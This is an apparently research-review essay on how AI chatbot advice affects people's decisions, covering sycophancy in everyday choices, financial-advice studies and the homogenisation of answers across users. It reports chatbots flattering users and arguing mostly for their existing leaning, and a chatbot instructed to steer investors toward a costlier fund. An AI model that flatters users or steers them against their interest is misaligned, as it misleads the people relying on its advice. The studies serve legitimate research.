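The content of the conversations suggests that information brought the two sides closer together. They ended up closer when the chatbot stated more facts, gave a smaller share of arguments for the person's leaning or, on tasks with a correct answer, mentioned a number near that answer. Of the three measures of sycophancy, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattering language worst. This fits Rathje and colleagues' experiment on facts and praise.

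These patterns do not prove that the arguments caused the change, since a person who is already wavering may draw more objections out of a chatbot. To reduce this problem, the researchers separately rated the chatbot's first reply, which responded to a ready-made message before participants had written anything themselves. Tasks in which that reply was more one-sided still showed less convergence.

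They also looked for signs that people had given more weight to objections because these were new to them, and found none. Supporting and opposing arguments had similar effects in opposite directions. Praise also didn't seem to make criticism easier to accept, since objections and facts were no more strongly linked to convergence when the chatbot also gave plenty of support.

People might have reconsidered simply because the chat gave them a few more minutes to think. The researchers doubt this, because people who chatted for longer did not converge more. But nearly all the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, which is too narrow a range to show much. The study had no group that spent three minutes thinking alone before deciding, which would have been a much better test. It also had no group that searched the web or asked a friend.

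The participants who chatted made smaller errors and felt more certain. Confusion could also draw people towards the middle of a scale, but it should have the opposite effect on their errors and certainty.

### From counting jobs to leaving a job

Most participants had thought about their decision for a minute or two before they stated a leaning, whereas the bookkeeper has been angry with her manager for months. In the model, people who are surer of their own view give advice less weight, so she would move less than the participants did. That alone would reduce the convergence but not turn it into divergence.

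A more serious difference is where the chatbot gets its information. In the experiment, the researchers wrote the opening message, so the chatbot usually began with a short, accurate description of the problem. The bookkeeper would write her own one-sided account, so the chatbot would have less unbiased evidence to pass on.

The stakes were also low. Most bonuses were a few dollars, and when a decision affected other people, they were anonymous strangers. The researchers found no significant difference between moral tasks and others, but they had weaker evidence for the moral ones, such as sharing money or contributing to a group fund. With the more cautious scoring of yes-or-no choices, the convergence in these tasks was only 0.07 standard deviations, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a convergence of 0.21 to a divergence of 0.07. It is therefore unclear whether the advice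 brought people's decisions closer together in these tasks, which are the most similar to the quarrels in the experiments on apologising.

Conlon and Schwardmann respond to the worry about unrepresentative tasks by arguing that social scientists have studied many of these decisions for decades because they reflect how people handle money, risk and fairness. They say an experiment on one emotional dilemma would be just as unrepresentative, and a researcher could pick the dilemma most likely to produce an alarming result. They accept that flattery may do more harm where people's identity is involved, and cite the experiments on politics and personal conflict as signs of this.

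About 87% of the chats ended before the four-minute limit, which suggests that people had as much time as they wanted for these small decisions. The chatbot was told to be brief, and its replies were usually about two sentences long. When the researchers removed that instruction, its first reply was twice as long but just as slanted. The first reply was also just as slanted when they stopped telling the chatbot that it was part of a study.

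People converged about as much in the last five tasks as in the first five, so an hour with flattering chatbots did not make them more likely to become entrenched. But each task involved a new decision, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone keeps returning to the same one.

### Whether the extra confidence was justified

After talking to either chatbot, people were more confident that they had made the best choice. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, some of that confidence was justified. One task was to estimate the weight of a bucket of sand. Twenty-five people had guessed 30 pounds on average, and another 75 had guessed 70. Participants knew that the true weight was the average of all hundred guesses, which is 60 pounds. If the chatbot explains that the larger group counts three times as much, someone leaning towards 70 and someone leaning towards the midpoint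 of 50 both get closer to the correct answer.

The researchers report how accuracy and confidence changed, but not how often people who said they were 80% sure were right. Without that comparison, it's hard to say whether confidence rose too far or people were too unsure to begin with.

The other 23 tasks have no measure of accuracy to compare with confidence, but the difference between the two chatbots suggests why people became more confident. The more sycophantic chatbot stated fewer facts than the baseline one, so if people had gained confidence only by learning something, it should have raised their confidence less. On these tasks it raised their confidence more, by 0.20 standard deviations compared with 0.13. At least the extra 0.07 therefore seems to come from approval, and part of the baseline chatbot's 0.13 may too, since it also flattered people.

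The tasks with correct answers provide weaker evidence of the same pattern. The two chatbots raised confidence about equally, but the more sycophantic one may have improved accuracy less. When the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, its improvement in accuracy fell to 0.04 and was no longer significant, while the baseline chatbot's stayed at 0.12.

A chatbot that flatters less can make people less confident in their opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People who talked to a version that put accuracy before agreement were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than people who talked to the ordinary version, although they changed their opinions about as often. The study had no group without a chatbot. Together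 with the thirty decisions, the study suggests that people gain confidence from an ordinary chatbot partly because it doesn't press objections.

Some of that confidence may still be useful. If the bookkeeper has thought her decision through, feeling sure of it could spare her weeks of indecision. But confidence becomes a problem if it stops her from asking her sister, or from noticing in the second month that the job search is going badly.

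### Better judgment or just more similar choices

In an early version of the paper, the main result was that AI advice "depolarizes" choices. In the October version, Conlon and Schwardmann write that choices "converge". The newer word is better, because depolarisation sounds like a good thing in itself. Convergence helps with the bucket of sand, since the correct answer lies between people's guesses. But there is no correct amount to give a stranger or correct amount of risk to take. A cautious person who moves towards the middle may have noticed something they had overlooked, or may have been talked out of a preference that suited them.

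The researchers conclude that AI advice today tends to improve judgment. They showed this for the seven tasks with correct answers. For the other tasks, they infer it from the similar pattern of convergence and from people's greater confidence, but flattery also makes people more confident.

Participants also guessed what share of other people had chosen the higher option, and after the baseline chat the two sides' guesses moved closer together too. The researchers take this as a sign that people learned something about others from the chatbot. If so, some participants may have changed their choice because their idea of what was normal had changed, rather than because they had found a better reason.

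Convergence also differs from homogenisation, because it concerns only the averages of two groups, and people within each group could become more varied as those averages move closer together. To test for homogenisation, researchers would need to compare how widely everyone's choices were spread with and without advice.

The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues shows how a chatbot could avoid giving everyone the same advice. About 420 people decided how much of a possible £97 prize to give to a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to another person and £30.40 with no advice, but none of the differences was significant. When the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, when it named an amount, it recommended £36.70 on average, close to the human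 advisers' £35.90. The researchers think it had adapted to the people it was talking to. If it had recommended its own choice instead, everyone would have heard the same extreme advice. Accommodating users can look like a fault in an adviser, but it may also keep large numbers of people from getting identical recommendations.

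## Investment and savings choices

Some decisions about money have a right answer. Anyone who pays more for the same fund ends up with less, so researchers can tell whether a chatbot's advice about fees was good. Advice about how much risk to take is harder to judge, because the right amount depends on what investors need and how much a fall in the market would worry them. The bookkeeper has to consider both fees and risk, because she has five months of savings and, after nine years at one firm, probably a pension.

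In studies of financial advice, chatbots have confirmed people's ideas, corrected them, or steered people towards a product, depending largely on what the researchers or users had asked the chatbot to do.

### Investors who chose like-minded sources

Investors were narrowing their own sources before chatbots existed. Cookson, Engelberg and Mullins (2023), in *Echo Chambers*, studied about 400,000 users of StockTwits, a social network for discussing shares. Users who expected a share to rise (bulls) were five times as likely to follow someone bullish about that share as users who expected it to fall (bears). Over 50 days, a bull therefore saw 62 more bullish messages and 24 fewer bearish ones than a bear did. Even professional investors showed this pattern.

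Beliefs that people formed this way were associated with more trading and lower returns, but the link may not be causal, since investors who look for agreement may pick shares badly for other reasons. The pattern resembles Nguyen's epistemic bubble, because investors who expected prices to rise had not necessarily learned to distrust those who expected them to fall.

If two investors who disagree about whether a share will rise both ask ChatGPT and get the same answer, their views may end up closer than those of two StockTwits users. If ChatGPT instead follows each investor's leaning, both get one-sided information without having to choose whom to follow, as they would on StockTwits.

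### Correcting a belief or only discussing it

In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) compared a chatbot that corrected people's mistaken beliefs about money with one that only discussed them. In the most informative of their three experiments, 721 Americans in full-time work rated their agreement with ten common misconceptions from −100 to 100, without being told that the statements were wrong. The misconceptions were about diversification, fund costs, or predicting markets from past performance.

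Each person explained why they found their highest-rated statement convincing. The researchers then randomly assigned people to talk with a GPT-4o chatbot told to correct the belief, talk with one told only to discuss it, or write their own reasons for it in a text box. A comparison group defined financial terms instead.

The correcting chatbot, which finance professors had supplied with arguments, weakened the belief by 49 points more than the comparison task did. The researchers dropped about a quarter of this group from the analysis, partly for writing too few relevant messages. If none of those people had changed their minds, the average effect would still have been about 37 points.

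The discussing chatbot had no detectable effect on the average belief, but 27.6% of its users became at least five points more convinced, compared with 10.8% of the comparison group and about 20% of those who wrote out their own reasons. For these users, discussing a mistaken belief with the chatbot seems to have had an echo chamber effect. Since the average hardly moved, many of the increases were probably small, or other users became less convinced and offset them. The two chatbots differed in more than their instructions, because only the correcting chatbot held an extended conversation.

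If the discussing chatbot supported a user's misconception, the cause may have been the model's own error rather than flattery. Ross and colleagues asked GPT-4o five times how far it agreed with each misconception. Its answers varied widely, and on average it agreed with several of them. The researchers did not test newer models, which may make fewer of these errors.

In another experiment with 239 people, the corrections still had a detectable effect ten days later among those who answered again. People had mostly moved to a neutral position instead of rejecting the misconception. The third experiment varied how advanced the explanations were. Explanations that matched people's own rating of their financial knowledge weakened the belief by 54 points, while explanations well below that level weakened it by only about half as much. People found the simpler explanations less convincing and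 the chatbot less competent. None of the experiments measured whether anyone changed their investments.

### A simulated lifetime of advice

Most people who ask a chatbot about money do so without instructions from finance professors. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied what would happen if people followed chatbots' answers to ordinary questions throughout their lives. They asked about 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to a chatbot in their own words, then ask it how much to spend and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. About half had used AI for financial advice or information in the previous three months.

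The researchers then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, a computer picked questions written by someone of similar age, income and employment, and changed any figures in them to match the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered the questions, and a second model turned its answers into dollar amounts. The simulation applied a year of pay changes, possible job loss and market returns before the next set of questions.

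One set of questions came from a 23-year-old earning about $30,000 who wanted "slow gain". The simulation put these questions to GPT-5.2 as if they came from a 22-year-old earning $29,480. GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund, saving 15% to 30% of income, and putting long-term savings in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. The second model converted this advice into $22,847 of spending, $1,000 in safe savings and $5,633 in diversified stocks.

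Choukhmane and colleagues compared the simulated results with what respondents said they owned. A third of respondents held no stocks, whereas more than 99% of the simulated people would hold some at some point. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000, but almost everyone who followed the advice had a substantial reserve by age 30. Individual stocks and riskier alternatives such as gold and cryptocurrency each made up only about 2% to 3% of their holders' wealth.

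These results probably make the chatbot's advice look better than it is. The simulated people followed every recommendation for decades and never had a divorce or a large medical bill, events that may explain why some of the real people had so little saved. The study also didn't compare the chatbot with human advice or a web search.

The advice went beyond the concerns people raised. Only 6% of respondents mentioned an emergency fund or other accessible cash, but 83% of the answers did. The bookkeeper might therefore get advice about her reserves even if she asked only about investing. But the respondents asked open questions, and the study did not test how GPT-5.2 would answer someone who had already decided to put everything into one share and wanted encouragement.

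### Where the advice fell short

The researchers also compared the advice with an economic model of how to save and invest over a lifetime. In that model, people keep their spending fairly steady by saving in good years and drawing on their savings in bad ones. GPT-5.2 was good at getting simulated people to save but less good at getting them to spend their savings. When they lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the advice cut their spending by about half too, even when they had plenty of savings. In the economic model, their spending hardly fell. The advice was also too cautious in retirement, when it usually kept withdrawals at or below the 4% of savings a year suggested by a popular rule of thumb.

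The questions people asked were part of the problem. Only 34% of respondents gave any dollar amounts when they described their finances, so GPT-5.2 often had no figure for a person's savings. The researchers also tried their own prompt, which listed all the person's finances, set out assumptions about the economy and asked for professional advice. With this prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner. The bookkeeper could get some of the same benefit by stating what she has saved and what she spends each month.

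If a rising market takes stocks from 60% to 65% of a portfolio, an investor who still wants 60% has to sell some. GPT-5.2's advice left almost all of this drift in place, even with the better prompt, whereas earlier research suggests that real investors undo about half of it. Choukhmane and colleagues think the advice leaves the drift in place because it usually concerns new savings and ignores what people already own.

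Women's and men's questions led to different advice. In their questions, men more often mentioned stocks and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and savings deposits. Simulated people who used only women's questions held 3.5 percentage points less in risky assets over their working lives and had about 4% less wealth at 60.

The researchers took the questions that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. The model recommended a share of risky assets 0.92 points lower for questions written by women than for those written by men, regardless of the label. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" lowered the share by another 0.54 points, regardless of who wrote the question. About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommendations therefore came from what people asked, and a third from the model's response to the stated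 gender.

The effect of the label resembles what Born and colleagues found in advice on job negotiations. The effect of the questions is less clearly a fault, because a woman who asks about safe deposits may want them. But if she asks only because nobody has told her about the alternatives, she will learn little about them from the answer.

### Asking for shares that beat the market

Models gave far riskier advice when asked to recommend stocks. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected recommendations from several models every day and found that the picks were undiversified and tended to be large companies whose shares had recently risen. ThinkAdvisor, a trade publication for financial advisers, reports that one version of ChatGPT recommended about 20 holdings, with 18% to 20% of the money in the chipmaker Nvidia.

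This looks like the opposite of the simulated lifetimes result, but a difference between models is unlikely to explain it because both studies used version 5.2 of OpenAI's model. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *AI managed household portfolios*, the requests were for a stock portfolio that would beat a market index over one year. Changing the wording or tone made no difference in early tests, but any such request rules out buying the index itself. It is a leading question of the kind that Leung and Urminsky studied. A chatbot can answer it fully without mentioning that most people might do better with an index fund.

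The recommended companies had also received nearly ten times as many news articles as the average listed company. Carlin and colleagues conclude that media attention largely drives the recommendations, though large companies with rising share prices attract more coverage anyway. According to Altiorem, the portfolios beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 1.7% over six months. After adjustment for the types of company they held, the advantage fell to 0.6% and was no longer statistically significant. An investor who saw only the first figure could easily see skill in what was a good half-year for large technology companies.

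### A chatbot with a fund to promote

A company that runs a chatbot can also decide in advance what the chatbot will recommend. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested this with a choice that had a correct answer. In an online experiment, investors decided how much of an income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index.

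One fund charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and took 3%. After these fees, someone investing 40 units a period keeps the equivalent of 34.6 units with the first fund (38 × 0.91) and 33.0 with the second (34 × 0.97). Someone investing 100 keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. Market returns scale both amounts equally, so the better fund depends only on how much is invested, not on the investor's appetite for risk. The first is better up to 66 units and the second from 67.

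Among investors who received no advice, 63.7% chose the better fund. Those who received advice talked to an adviser that was trying to promote one of the two funds, picked at random. The table shows how many of them still chose the better fund.

| Adviser | When it promoted the better fund | When it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated owner | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
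| Another participant, on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial adviser, on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Compared with no advice, the chatbot with no stated owner raised good choices by 23.6 points when it promoted the better fund and cut them by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The bad advice came from the chatbot's instructions, since the model, GPT-5 mini, was right 99% of the time when researchers asked it neutrally which fund was better. The advice took little conversation to work, as investors most often sent just one message.

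Greubel and colleagues found that chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary participants, both when promoting the better fund and when promoting the worse one. The chatbots' advantage over professional financial advisers was smaller and less certain, partly because only 200 investors talked to an adviser. The advisers did about as well as the chatbots at selling the worse fund. The researchers recruited the groups on different days, but adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed the main results.

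Hardwig would let a layperson refuse to defer to an adviser with a stake in the answer. The investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might gain from their choice, but they followed its advice as readily as the others did. They were not told which fund would pay the bank, though they could have guessed from the advice. Among people whose chatbot had no stated owner, those steered towards the worse fund later rated their satisfaction at 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 for those steered towards the better one. With ratings this close, the bookkeeper could not rely on feeling dissatisfied to warn her of bad advice.

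The researchers had assigned the chatbot's answer, as in the experiment on ranking drug companies, so sycophancy does not explain its influence. But the choice between funds involved only a few pounds, and people may check more carefully before they move a pension.

### How much of a recommendation reaches the portfolio

Most investors can follow a recommendation partway, whereas people choosing between two funds can only accept or reject it. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how far people follow AI recommendations. In spring 2024, 400 employees in South Korea divided an imaginary pension among eleven products. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could change their choices. Participants earned a small bonus based on how their final portfolio performed in a computer simulation.

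Pass-through here means the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. It would be 100% if everyone copied the advice they saw and zero if everyone ignored it. One group saw a recommendation to put 60% of the money in high-risk products and the other saw one for 20%, a gap of 40 points. After an adjustment for people's first choices, the groups' final portfolios were 13.7 points apart on average, so pass-through was 34%. Across all eleven products, it was 37%, with a plausible range of 30% to 43%.

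After seeing the recommendation, 81% of people changed their portfolio, and nearly all of them moved towards the recommended one. On average they moved only about halfway, but they might still have counted as following the advice under the British trial's yes-or-no question. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

Seeing the riskier recommendation raised the expected return of people's portfolios and its variability. It did not detectably change their Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk by dividing the return above that of a safe product by the size of the swings. For example, a portfolio expected to earn 2 points more than the safe product, with swings of 4, has a ratio of 0.5, as does one expected to earn 4 points more with swings of 8.

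This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the advice was useless. The two recommendations had fairly similar ratios, so choosing one over the other could not have made much difference. The calculation also assumes that the products' returns are uncorrelated, and a modest correlation would change which recommendation had the better ratio. Everyone received advice, so the experiment does not show whether people would have done better without it.

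Some people were hard to influence because they misjudged their own portfolio. After the task, 27% said that their first portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but this was true of only 3%. Those who were wrong moved about 14% of the way from their first portfolio to the recommended one, compared with 26% for everyone else. Both groups changed their portfolios by about the same amount, but less of the change was toward the recommendation among those who were wrong.

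People seem to keep their existing views out of overconfidence, even when the adviser does not flatter them. But the researchers asked about the portfolios only after people had made their final choices, so some may have overstated the merits of their first choice to justify keeping it.

### Whether AI advice makes investors herd

Investors herd when they buy or sell the same things at the same time because they copy one another or follow the same source. A popular chatbot could cause this by recommending the same shares to everyone.

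The Korean results suggest that advice would make portfolios more alike but far from identical. Including those who changed nothing, people moved about 41% of the way towards the recommendation they saw. Suppose the bookkeeper has 30% of her pension in stocks, a colleague has 70%, and a chatbot recommends 60% to both. If each moves 40% of the way, she ends up at 42% and he at 66%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 24.

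People who ask a chatbot the same investment question might not get the same recommendation. When Choi and colleagues gave two models the same request 100 times each, the most common portfolio came up 32 times with GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times with GPT-4o. The researchers showed participants only each model's most common portfolio, whereas people asking for themselves would have seen more variety.

Investment advice also varies with the chatbot. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each advised the same 1,000 invented clients five times, each time choosing a portfolio with 30%, 60% or 90% in stocks. All three relied mainly on the client's tolerance for risk and how long the money would stay invested, but they differed significantly in how much risk they favoured overall. Only Claude's recommendations depended on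 gender and type of employment, while Gemini's were slightly more cautious for clients who were not white.

If one model recommended 60% in stocks and another 90%, their users' stock allocations would differ by about 11 percentage points at the Korean pass-through rate. This is a rough estimate, because people may respond differently to a live conversation than to a column of figures. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar lifetime results from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, so averages over many users and years may hide differences that matter to a single client.

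Similar portfolios are not always a sign of harmful herding. If GPT-5.2 persuaded a million people to buy funds that track the whole market, their portfolios would look much alike, but each person would depend less on any one company. The recommendations that Carlin and colleagues collected are more worrying, because a million people who asked for shares to beat the market could all put much of their money into Nvidia and lose money together if it fell. Their purchases might also push up its price for a while, which would make the advice look good.

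None of these studies shows that chatbots are causing herding, because none observed the trades of people who had asked one for advice. The simulated investors did not influence prices, the Korean pensions were imaginary, and Carlin and colleagues recorded what models recommended without checking whether anyone bought it. To detect herding, researchers would need to compare the trading records of chatbot users with those of similar investors who read the same news but did not use a chatbot. Otherwise they could mistake the effect of a headline for the effect of AI, especially since the models seem more likely to recommend companies in the news. An update to a popular model would provide a good test. If the update changed which shares the chatbot recommended, and its users' purchases shifted within days while other investors' did not, the news would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

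## Whether many users get the same answer

A group can hear fewer views overall even when each member hears more. Suppose a hundred people are thinking of leaving their jobs, and each asks a friend. Each friend raises two considerations, and forty different ones come up across the hundred conversations. If all hundred people instead ask a chatbot that gives everyone the same six, each person hears three times as many considerations, but the group hears six instead of forty. A bookkeeper in the group might then miss one she needed, such as that her firm pays a bonus after ten years' service.

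Something similar happened on a small scale in the Washington Post experiment. Readers who got AI answers each saw more topics, but they also had more topics in common with one another. Most research on homogenisation measures how similar chatbots' answers are. Far fewer studies have measured whether people's decisions become more similar as a result.

### How similar the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, the collection of real ChatGPT conversations that also supplied most of the public data on requests for verdicts. GPT-4o classified 26,070 of them as open-ended, meaning they had many right answers rather than one. More than half of these asked for creative writing, and 15% asked for help with brainstorming. The researchers picked 100 open-ended queries and put each one to 25 models, 50 times per model.

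To compare the answers, they used a program that turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as an arrow. Texts with similar content get arrows that point in similar directions. The similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same query had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of the model Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". When someone checks one chatbot's advice with another, agreement between the two is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks. If both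 advise the bookkeeper to find another job before resigning, they may have learned that advice from the same texts.

One of the queries was "Write a metaphor about time", and most answers compared time to a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, had a model label 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. A river appeared in 90.2% of them, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. In answers they collected from 15 other, mostly newer models, a river appeared in 80.5%. But time was an unusually favourable example for the hivemind claim, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, which included love, food and the internet.

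Schaeffer and colleagues mainly object that Jiang and colleagues compare their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated queries, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question would score higher, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the comparison as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues instead looked at pairs of answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as a river and a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the first comparison suggests. The measure could be quite misleading for personal advice. Advice to the bookkeeper to quit and advice to stay might well score 0.7, since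 both would discuss savings, notice periods and the job market.

People have long compared time to a river, so their answers might be repetitive too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to test this in a small pilot with paid online workers, but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the answers came from AI. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave models and people standard creativity tests and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after adjusting for how the answers were structured. The gap may be different for advice, because those tests call for unusual answers, while someone asking about a job usually wants a sound one.

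Users can get less common ideas by asking for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The bookkeeper could ask what people in her position tend to overlook, but she would first have to suspect that the standard answer left something out.

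### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, avoided some of these problems by counting the separate claims in models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 requests, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, on 155 topics, including democracy, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. A language model broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims. A second program grouped claims that implied each other, so the same claim in different words counted once.

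They summarised the variety of claims on each topic with a formula that ecologists use for species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i, and D is the effective number of distinct claims, like the effective number of topics in the Washington Post experiment. If a model makes four distinct claims, and one accounts for 85% of the total and the others for 5% each, D is 1.8 rather than 4. Larger samples turn up more rare claims, so the researchers trimmed the samples until each covered about the same share of what its source could produce.

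The researchers compared the models with web search, using up to 40 pages that Google returned for each topic. The pages contained an effective 3,110 distinct claims on average, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was at least 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and the researchers think the true gap is larger because they could not fully adjust the search results. Giving models search results before they answered made their claims significantly more varied, but on average still less varied than those on the web pages.

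Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in three of the four model families, but not in Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest gains over their predecessors. This counts against the view that chatbots' answers are steadily narrowing. Within a generation, however, larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and settle on the same phrasing of a topic.

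These figures measure the range of claims each source offers, not the range people take in. Hardly anyone reads 40 pages, and if most searchers open the same two or three, together they may see a narrower range of claims than chatbot users who word their questions differently. The count also includes false claims, so a model could score higher by making more varied mistakes. Wright and colleagues tested only encyclopaedic topics, nothing like the bookkeeper's question, for which a search might turn up forums where people describe how quitting went for them.

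### When models learn from people who learned from models

Wright and colleagues warn that search results would stop adding variety if AI came to write most web pages. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) extends this concern to people's beliefs. Suppose many users hear from a chatbot that a job search takes three months. They repeat the figure in their own messages, developers train the next version on those messages, and the new version gives the figure with more confidence. Users take this as fresh evidence, although it comes partly from their own messages.

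In their formal model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person keeps making observations that are imprecise but right on average. In every round, the AI combines everyone's beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each person combines their own observations with the AI's latest answer, giving it a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Nobody realises that the AI's answer already contains their earlier belief, so everybody counts that belief twice.

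The confidence that the AI passes on to its users comes back to it multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If this product is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the echo grows with every round and soon outweighs the new observations, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 in each direction are enough to push the product above 1, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

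The theorem does not show how wrong the group will be. If the true length of a job search is six months, a group stuck at 5.9 months still counts as locked in. The model also assumes that people never talk to one another and that the AI learns only from its users, whereas a real chatbot can look up employment statistics. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and independent sources work against lock-in, and that people may trust each source less as the group grows.

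The researchers also analysed about 838,000 real WildChat conversations from 167,000 users over a year, measuring how varied the ideas in the users' own messages were. Their main analysis covered ideas about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The trend in variety turned downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, adjusting for time and other differences. Variety was lower after updates on all six of their measures, but the drop was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was the main measure.

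This is weak evidence that beliefs are locking in. No comparison group kept the old version or went without a chatbot, so something else that changed around those dates could explain the drops. Messages also show what people chose to write about, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who finds a new version good at one task may use it more for that task. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred. They also did not trace any particular belief from users into a model and back.

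### Whether people's choices become more alike

People who write or design with AI produce somewhat more similar work. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of such work and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. However, similar wording can make this loss look larger than it is. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 880,000 texts in which AI made people's writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning.

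In the most relevant experiment on advice, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans wrote advice for people with real dilemmas, such as whether to accept a more senior job in another city when one's partner prefers the current one. First, 150 of them discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The comparison group read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

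All three chatbots shifted people's priorities the same way, towards personal interests such as achievement and away from obligations to others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale compared with reading the summary, and had largely gone by the next task. People's values and written advice did not become detectably more alike, which is compatible with the shift because people who all move by the same amount in the same direction remain as far apart as before. But everyone in the comparison group who had the same dilemma read the same summary, which could have made their advice more alike too. With only 50 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest change in how varied the advice was.

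A larger experiment, on politics, directly measured the spread of opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann's study of thirty decisions did not, though it found that people with opposite leanings moved closer together. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models, while a comparison group talked to a model about travel. The six models shifted opinions in similar ways. But the spread of opinions grew slightly after the policy chats, by about 0.1 points on a 0-to-10 scale, and the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant.

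Hewitt and colleagues also had results from earlier events at which citizens discussed the same proposals with one another, read balanced briefing material and questioned experts. The spread of opinions shrank by 0.13 points at those events. Talking to other people seems to have made opinions more alike, while talking to a chatbot did not. The formats differed in many ways, but the comparison suggests that human advice can homogenise people's views too.

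Choices may become more alike when people leave them entirely to AI. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), by Sandra Matz and colleagues, examines AI agents that decide what people buy, watch or do. According to Columbia Business School's summary, across thousands of real-world choices, people who relied on these agents chose more like other people and varied their choices less over time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that in software, the choices programmers left to an AI model converged on common defaults, while those they made themselves stayed varied. The study could not establish that AI was the cause.

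If personal advice works the same way, how people ask may matter as much as how many ask. Someone who types "What should I do?" relies on the chatbot to list the options as well as choose among them, while someone who asks how to negotiate a four-day week with a manager she dislikes has already made the choices on which she is most likely to differ from other people.

### Different advice for different people

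Chatbots do not give everyone the same advice, because users describe different circumstances. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) posed as different kinds of people and asked six models for help with giving up smoking. Every model mentioned approved prescription medicines less often to teenagers than to adults, with gaps of 32 to 67 percentage points. Five of the six also gave fewer facts to people who seemed to have healthcare expertise than to people who showed none.

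Some of these differences are probably sensible, since doctors treat teenagers differently. But they don't mean that people hear more views. The model may leave out a fact when answering a nurse who smokes, because it assumes she already knows it, yet include it for others. Yousefi and colleagues tried to correct this with an instruction listing the core facts every user should receive, which narrowed the differences in all six models.

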